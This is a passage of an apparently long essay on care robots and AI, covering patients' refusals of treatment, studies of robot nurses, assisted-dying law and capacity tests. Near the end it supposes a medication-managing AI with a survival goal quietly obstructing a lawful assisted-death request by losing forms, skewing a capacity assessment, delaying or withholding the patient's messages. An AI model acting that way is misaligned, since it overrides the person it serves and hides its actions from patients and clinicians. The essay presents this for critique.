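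None of this tests a fatal refusal. The doctor in the story thinks the patient might be in danger without the antibiotic, but the nurse has information that it isn't strictly necessary, so participants were judging force that might well have been pointless. In the version where the patient dies, the cause is a sudden illness with no stated connection to the antibiotic. The nurse could also respect the patient only by disobeying the doctor, so some participants may have favored the robot for defying the doctor. Participants might answer differently if the antibiotic would certainly have saved the patient.

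A later experiment gave 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, a gentler version of the story. The patient has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The nurse, human or robot, explains why she should take it and then either respects her decision or tells her, without using force, that she will have to take it anyway.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Nurse respects the refusal | Nurse insists |
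|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

This time, moral acceptability did not differ significantly between the robot nurse and the human nurse. The most likely reason is that the robot only talked, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Acceptability also did not depend on whether the nurse described the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it. But participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30).

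The last two rows of the table suggest a problem with measuring a robot's success by how much people trust it. Participants thought it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they found the nurse who insisted slightly more competent and trustworthy. A company that asked its customers only about trust might conclude that its robot should insist. However, the differences are small, and the researchers recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances. About 70% were women, and few had ever needed care at home themselves.

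### When people have agreed to the robot

People who might live or work with a care robot gave more complicated answers. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, held 21 focus groups with 122 people in the Netherlands, Britain and France: 55 older people, 30 relatives and other informal carers, and 37 professionals. The groups discussed Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers that would heal faster if she moved about. Her robot keeps suggesting a walk to the window. She ignores it, has it fetch her drinks, and tells the nurse that she is moving more.

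Most of the older people thought that Marie should stay in control of her life even if she chose badly. One French participant said of older people that "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Older people, informal carers and professionals all liked reminders about medicine, provided the robot didn't nag or interrupt a good film. Informal carers and professionals gave less weight to the choices of people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals wanted the robot to go against its owner's wishes when safety was at stake. But several people worried that if the robot refused to fetch Marie a drink so that she had to get up, she would go without and become dehydrated.

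Participants' views changed when they thought about how Marie had come to have the robot. Many assumed that she had agreed to it and so thought she ought to cooperate, even when it was irritating. A Dutch participant said that having chosen the robot, "you also have to accept the things it does". Some informal carers would have taken it away from someone who kept ignoring it and given it to somebody else. The older people who said that a user should always be in charge often also said that she should honour what she had agreed to.

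Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, analysed discussions of three more stories from these focus groups. Participants often settled a conflict by imagining an earlier agreement and asking what it would have covered. This suggests people think prior agreement matters, but the study didn't measure how much. The stories never mentioned an agreement, and the study didn't compare groups who had been told of one with groups who hadn't. Marie's ulcers were also not an immediate threat to her life. Some groups had a dominant speaker, and 79% of participants were women.

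An imagined agreement is also easy to extend too far. If Marie agreed to a robot that reminds her to take antibiotics, she hasn't agreed to one that withholds water, let alone one that holds her down. Agreeing to have a robot doesn't specify when others may override her, as a self-binding directive does.

Recent research has found a similar preference for autonomy, with similar exceptions. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives, therapists and care staff all agreed that a resident could turn down a therapy session when the robot reminded him of it. But safety could come first when staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards. Some caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) thought robots could increase patients' autonomy, but one warned that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine moved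 them into bed, even if they had not refused.

Louis's story comes closest to a survival requirement among those Draper and Sorell used. He is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. He refuses because he doesn't want them rushing round each time.

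One British professional would have told Louis that an alert was "the bare minimum", and that without it nobody could support him at home. This would be bargaining with Louis rather than overriding his refusal, and carers are entitled to say what they can cope with. But his agreement wouldn't show that he wanted the alerts if his only alternative was a care home. One older participant made much the same point about Marie, assuming that nobody had told her to take the robot or go into care.

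Louis and his family might still find terms he would accept without being threatened. The robot could wait half an hour after a fall and call them only if he was still on the floor and hadn't told it he was all right. He could then deal with most of his falls in private, and he wouldn't have to lie there for hours again.

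## Requests for assisted death

The woman with terminal cancer may refuse any treatment, and a well-designed AI would let her. But she has asked the AI that manages her medication to help her die sooner, which is a different request. People often treat the two as the same, reasoning that if she may refuse everything that keeps her alive, asking for help to die is just a firmer version of that decision.

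Other people can comply with a person's refusal by stopping and leaving her body alone, but a request for assisted death requires somebody to act. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman, who take no side on whether assisted dying should be legal, describe how English law separates the two in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*. Treating a competent adult without her consent is an assault, so her refusal stands even if her reasons are bad or she gives none. She has no matching right to help to die. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that people have a right to decide how and when their lives end, but it has not recognised a right to somebody else's assistance.

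Someone who refuses treatment may not want to die. The man with the infection, for example, would much rather live. Refusing treatment and requesting assisted death also call for different information. When the woman considers another course of chemotherapy, her doctor can tell her what the next few weeks will probably be like with it and without it. As Owen and colleagues point out, nobody can give her such facts about being dead, so a conversation about ending her life can't follow the usual pattern.

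### Killing and letting die

The traditional explanation is that a doctor who gives a lethal dose kills the patient, while one who stops treatment lets her die, and killing is worse. Rachels (1975) argued against this in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* with two cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and goes under by himself, and Jones watches him drown. Jones only lets the boy die, yet he seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself.

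Rachels had two further arguments. If a doctor agrees that a patient in agony need not go on living and stops treatment, the patient may take days to die and suffer more, which is an odd result if suffering was the reason for stopping. The distinction can also make a life depend on something irrelevant. Some babies with Down's syndrome were born with a blocked intestine that a fairly simple operation would have fixed, and some parents and doctors chose not to operate because of the Down's syndrome. Babies with the syndrome but no blockage lived. Rachels said that, whatever anyone thinks about the value of such lives, the state of the intestine shouldn't decide whether a baby lives.

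The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the main replies. Scott Hill objects that the bath cases aren't alike, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die and Smith couldn't. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds the boy already drowning and kills him anyway. That seems worse than what Smith or Jones did, which is hard to explain unless killing is worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan argues more generally that a factor can matter in some combinations and not in others, so one pair of cases can't show that it never matters.

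Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful. He thinks the distinction between killing and letting die is about how much justification an act needs, not how wicked someone is for doing it without justification. The police need less of an excuse to enter a house than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by the neighbour. In the same way, Smith and Jones can be equally bad even if killing generally needs a much better reason than letting die.

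Quinn bases this on a person's say over her own body. Others may not harm her unless she wishes it. So if the woman with cancer competently asks to die, killing her doesn't violate her right not to be harmed, and Quinn's distinction doesn't show that helping her would be wrong. The distinction doesn't give her a claim on anyone's help either, since on his view rights to aid are weaker than rights against interference. Someone can therefore think that doctors may help her but don't have to.

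In *Voluntary Active Euthanasia*, the philosopher Brock (1992) doubted that stopping life support is letting die. His example is a competent woman with motor neurone disease who depends on a ventilator and keeps asking her doctor to remove it. Suppose her greedy son removes it first, while she is sedated, and says he merely allowed her to die of her disease. Nobody would accept this. But the doctor would have performed the same physical act, so Brock concluded that the doctor would be killing her too. In his view, the doctor's act is justified and the son's isn't, because the doctor has her consent, a good motive and the authority to do it.

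If Brock is right, an AI whose designer has banned it from killing would have to keep a patient like Ms B on her ventilator. A safer ban would specify what it covers and exempt stopping a treatment that a competent person has refused.

### How courts separate them

In the 1990s, New York let dying patients on life support have it removed but did not let doctors help other dying patients end their lives. Three doctors and three patients sued, arguing that the state was treating similar people differently. A federal appeals court agreed and called removing life support "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide".

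The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). The Court first reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, while a patient who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug. It then reasoned that a doctor who honours a refusal may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, but a doctor who assists a suicide must intend her death. It also held that the right to refuse treatment comes from an old right not to be touched without consent, not from a general right to hasten death.

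Brock's greedy son is a problem for the argument from causation, because his mother also dies of her disease. The argument from intent has exceptions, since a doctor who stops a ventilator may well hope that the patient dies quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded in a footnote that intentions won't differ in every case and said that the line may sometimes be unclear, but it thought the state could still rely on the distinction. The ruling let states ban assisted suicide but didn't require them to, and Oregon's law permitting it came into force later that year.

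The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar complaint in *Karsai v. Hungary* (2024). The court linked refusing treatment to the rule that doctors need a patient's consent, and said that assisted dying may carry risks of abuse beyond those of refusing treatment. These reasons seem stronger than the American ones because they don't depend on deciding what caused a death.

### Rules in Oregon, Canada and the Netherlands

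| | Oregon | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Adults whom doctors expect to die within six months | Adults with a serious and incurable condition, even if death isn't near | People with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement, even if death isn't near |
| Capacity | Two doctors must agree; if either suspects that a disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, a mental health specialist must see her | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners must agree, and the patient normally has to consent again at the end | The doctor must be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered, and an independent doctor must give an opinion |
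| Requests | Two spoken and one written | One written, then the final consent | No fixed number |
| Waiting period | 15 days between the spoken requests, unless the patient will probably die sooner | None if death is reasonably foreseeable; otherwise at least 90 days for the assessment | None |

Repeated requests and waiting periods are both ways to check that a person's wish to die lasts. They are hardest on people with the least time left. For a woman with two months to live, Oregon's 15-day wait is a quarter of her remaining life. The Netherlands relies instead on the doctor's judgement, and a committee reviews every reported case afterwards.

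Parliament came close to legalising assisted dying in England and Wales. The House of Commons approved a bill by 23 votes in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords, where it faced more than 1,200 amendments. Lauren Edwards MP brought it back as the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. The Commons rejected it at second reading on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports. The bill would have covered adults with less than six months to live, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, told the House that when he has to judge whether someone has six months left, he is "as often wrong as I am right".

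Helping someone to die remains a crime in England and Wales. According to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*, Scotland's parliament rejected its own bill earlier in 2026, while Jersey and the Isle of Man had passed laws that were still waiting for royal assent in September.

Under the English bill, someone with a treatable chronic illness could become eligible to request an assisted death by refusing treatment until the illness became terminal. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2026), in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill CLADD briefing June 2026*, see no way to resolve this conflict. Excluding such people would mean they had to accept unwanted treatment to become eligible, while including them would extend the law well beyond people who were dying anyway.

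### A capacity test built for something else

The bill took its test of capacity from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which Parliament wrote mainly for people who can't consent to the care they need. *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill – capacity* (Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman, 2025) explains why the test is poorly suited to requests for assisted death. The Act's presumption of capacity protects a patient who refuses treatment from being treated by force, but if she asks for help to die, an assessor who can't resolve a doubt about her capacity has to find her capable, and the process goes ahead. Owen and his colleagues propose dropping the presumption and requiring assessors to satisfy themselves that she can decide.

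Both rules put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to do something to her, even though one looks like the reverse of the other. A doctor has to show that she lacks capacity before forcing an antibiotic on her, and that she has capacity before helping her die.

Failing the test also has different consequences. If she fails it when refusing treatment, somebody else decides in her best interests, but if she fails it when requesting an assisted death, the request goes no further, because nobody else could decide that such a death was in her best interests. *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* (2024) argues that places which adopted the widely used test of four abilities have overlooked that this decision is different in kind. No court in England and Wales has worked out what a person must understand to decide to end her life, and Owen and colleagues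 cite research that found no validated test for that decision anywhere.

### How settled is a wish to die?

In a study by Chochinov and colleagues (1999), 168 cancer patients in palliative care rated their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Their ratings changed by less than 10 points on average, but each patient's largest change averaged about 33 points over 12 hours and 68 points over 30 days. Emanuel and colleagues (2000) interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans, of whom 10.6% had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. In follow-up interviews with the survivors some months later, about half of those who had been considering it had changed their minds, and almost as many others had started to consider it.

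Among terminally ill people, the desire to die sooner is strongly linked to depression. *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (Wilson Jones, 2026) cites a study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients, 17% of whom strongly desired a quicker death. Among those with major depression, 47% did, compared with 12% of the rest. The desire was not significantly associated with how intense patients' pain was. Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist who has worked with dying patients for decades, writes that none of her own patients who at first wanted to die still wanted to hasten death after proper support. She doesn't claim that this will always happen, and patients referred to a psychiatrist are presumably more likely than most to have a condition a psychiatrist can treat.

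The same figures also support the other side. Only about one patient in six was depressed, so the 12% is a share of a much larger group, and a little over half of the patients with a strong desire to die did not have major depression. Depression also doesn't automatically remove a patient's capacity to decide.

Wanting to die on a bad evening is also different from asking a doctor for help and then going through the assessments. In Canada, people made 19,660 formal requests in 2023 and withdrew 496 of them (2.5%). This suggests that most people who make a formal request have made up their minds, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because people who die within weeks of asking have little time to reconsider.

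The checks miss some people with depression. Ganzini and colleagues (2008) studied 58 people in Oregon who had asked for help to die or contacted an organisation about it, and 15 of them met the criteria for depression. Three of the 18 who received a prescription were depressed, and all three used it. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show that any of the three lacked capacity, but the findings are a good reason for a specialist to see more of these patients.

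### Suicide prevention and lawful help

A health service that offers assisted death will still have a duty to prevent suicide, and the same patient may be eligible for assisted death and covered by that duty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026) explains that suicide prevention in England and Wales makes no exception for the terminally ill, and asks whether such an exception could begin at diagnosis, when the patient has six months to live, or when they have six days. Clinicians use essentially the same tools to identify suicidal thoughts and a wish to hasten death, and their first response to both is the same. The International Association for Suicide Prevention said in December 2025 that everyone who expresses a wish to die should get help of the same quality, and that nobody working in the field should treat some people as "better off dead".

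Supporters of assisted dying answer that a dying woman is choosing between two deaths, not between life and death. That is true in many cases, but clinicians reject the stronger claim that terminally ill people are never suicidal, and a six-month limit is only as reliable as the prognosis. That the limit is arbitrary isn't a decisive objection, since laws often set arbitrary age limits. Still, people just on either side of it will be very much alike, yet one will be sent a crisis team while the other can apply for assisted death.

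The tension is worse for an AI, because it sees the same words, "I want to die", whoever types them. OpenAI's self-harm rule, which makes no exception for competent people, seems right as a *first* response, even to the woman with cancer. The AI should ask what has happened, find out whether she is in danger now, and help her reach someone who can help with her pain or fear tonight. But if it gives the same answer on the tenth day, after her doctor has begun a lawful assessment, it is no longer responding to what she says.

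### What the AI should and shouldn't do

Suppose the woman lives somewhere that allows assisted death, and her AI has a survival requirement. The requirement might stop the AI from taking part or from telling her about the law, depending on how the designer wrote it. It might also make the AI alert other people or obstruct the process.

There is a strong case for keeping the AI from taking part in an assisted death. An AI can't examine the patient, a flaw in its judgement would recur in every home with a copy, and anybody who got into her account could make the request in her name. She loses little if the AI is kept out, because wherever assisted dying is legal, clinicians assess the patient and remain responsible. Medical Brief reports that no jurisdiction lets an autonomous AI do this work. Brock, who supported legal euthanasia, held that patients can't compel a doctor to act against the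 doctor's own values. The AI should pass her request on to a clinician who can consider it, as it should with a request like Ms B's.

But "taking part" has to mean something narrow, or the AI couldn't even put the assessment in her calendar.

Not telling her what the law allows is much harder to defend. She would make the same decision with less information, and she might travel abroad for an assisted death while she is still well enough to go, or do something desperate alone, because she didn't know she could ask her own doctor. An AI can explain who is eligible, whom to ask and what palliative care could offer without discussing methods. But it should wait for her to raise the subject, because a company that pays for her care saves money when she dies, and a suggestion from its software would be hard to distinguish from pressure.

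Whether the AI should alert anyone depends on what it has noticed. If the patient is about to harm herself, it should call for help as it would for anybody else. If her son took over her bank account in March and she first asked for assisted death in April, the AI should tell the assessing doctor. It should not tell a daughter who opposes the decision when the appointment is, because that would betray the patient and quite possibly stop the appointment from going ahead. The AI should explain to the patient in advance whom it would and wouldn't contact, and why.

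Obstruction is what a survival goal would favour most, since it takes neither force nor argument. The AI could lose a form, or skew her capacity assessment in the ways open to the teacher's robot. Delay alone might be enough: about 15% of the people who made requests in Canada in 2023 died of something else first. (Some of them would probably never have gone ahead.)

An AI that neither obstructs nor assists a person who asks for help to die has deferred to her. Deferring removes the AI's reason to stop her, but doesn't give it a reason to help. An AI that controls her only way of asking is an exception. For example, if she can no longer speak and writes to her doctor through the AI, it would override her by not delivering the message.

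### A request made years earlier

In 2016 a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. After her diagnosis, she had written that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to go into a home for people with dementia. In 2015 she revised the document to say that she wanted it when *she* thought the time was right. By the time she entered the home, she could no longer discuss the matter. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it wasn't so bad yet.

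The doctor consulted the family and two independent doctors and decided to go ahead. She didn't tell the woman what would happen that day, and secretly sedated her first. The woman stirred and tried to get up, and her relatives held her. Prosecutors charged the doctor. It was the first such case since the Dutch law took effect in 2002. The prosecutors argued that the doctor should have tried harder to find out whether the woman still wanted to die.

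A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express her will if the request covers that situation and the law's other conditions are met, including unbearable suffering. The doctor may interpret an unclear document according to what the patient evidently meant, and needn't ask her to confirm it if she can't understand the question. But the doctor must watch for anything she says or does that counts against going ahead.

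The revised document was hard to interpret because it left the timing to a woman who could no longer choose it. It could be read as a request for euthanasia in the condition she was by then in, or as a request to be consulted, in which case her answer was "not yet". The Supreme Court let the lower court's reading stand, but many Dutch doctors were understandably uneasy.

Canada has a stricter rule. A patient whose death is reasonably foreseeable, and whom assessors have already approved, can waive the final consent in case she loses capacity before an agreed date. The waiver no longer applies if she then refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, apart from involuntary reactions to being touched. Under that rule, the Dutch doctor would probably have had to stop. The rule lets what a patient expresses now override what she decided earlier, which is easier to accept for an act that ends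 a life than it would be for Margo's refusal of an antibiotic.

The Dutch ruling permits doctors to act but doesn't require them to, and few do. Of the 336 people with dementia whose euthanasia doctors reported in 2023, only eight were at an advanced stage. If such a patient had an AI, its most useful contribution would be an accurate record. An AI with a survival goal would report every "not yet", and one told to carry out her written request for euthanasia would report every "I want to die", but the doctor needs a dated record of both.

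### An avatar instead of a psychiatrist

Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor and right-to-die campaigner, wants to give an AI a much larger role. He invented a device that people can use to end their own lives. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026) reports his proposal that an on-screen avatar, instead of a psychiatrist, should talk to the user and judge whether she has mental capacity. If she passes, the device is available to her for 24 hours, after which she has to take the test again.

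Nitschke's main argument is that human assessors are inconsistent. He says he has often seen one patient visit three psychiatrists and get "four different answers". He also thinks psychiatrists' own views about suicide influence their assessments. Both claims have some support. Experienced doctors often disagree when they assess patients with mild dementia. Ganzini and colleagues (2000) surveyed American forensic psychiatrists and found that those with ethical objections to assisted suicide wanted a stricter standard of competence for it.

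A consistent test can still be wrong in the same way every time. If three psychiatrists disagree, their disagreement shows that the case is doubtful, and somebody can look into it. A single avatar gives only one answer, so the doubt stays hidden. Disagreement between assessors is a reason to use several of them and to settle what the test should measure, a question that replacing them with software leaves open.

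A campaigner who believes that any adult of sound mind has a right to die could also, without meaning to, build an avatar that passes people too easily. Farrant cites critics who worry that the avatar would mistake distress for informed consent, and that nobody could see how it reached its decisions. Nitschke acknowledges that it may be biased and says his team will do what it can about that. He also says he hasn't found a single psychiatrist who likes the idea.

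Repeated attempts are another danger. Suppose the avatar wrongly passes someone who lacks capacity one time in ten, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries every day for a week has a 52% chance of passing at least once. A fixed waiting period guards against this because the person must give the same answer on different days, whereas someone who can retake a test needs only one good day or one well-rehearsed attempt. It is also unclear what the avatar could do about a relative sitting just out of view.

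Nobody has independently validated the software, though Nitschke says early versions work. It was not used when a 64-year-old woman used the device in Switzerland in 2024. Futurism quotes Nitschke as saying that the AI wasn't working then and that a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her. The Swiss authorities opened criminal proceedings over her death and said the device was incompatible with Swiss law.

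The avatar would be difficult to validate even if everyone involved cooperated, because researchers have no validated test to compare it with and couldn't follow up the people it wrongly passed. For now, Nitschke hopes to run it alongside psychiatrists. That could be a worthwhile experiment on volunteers who aren't asking to die, as long as the avatar's answer doesn't give anyone access to a means of dying.
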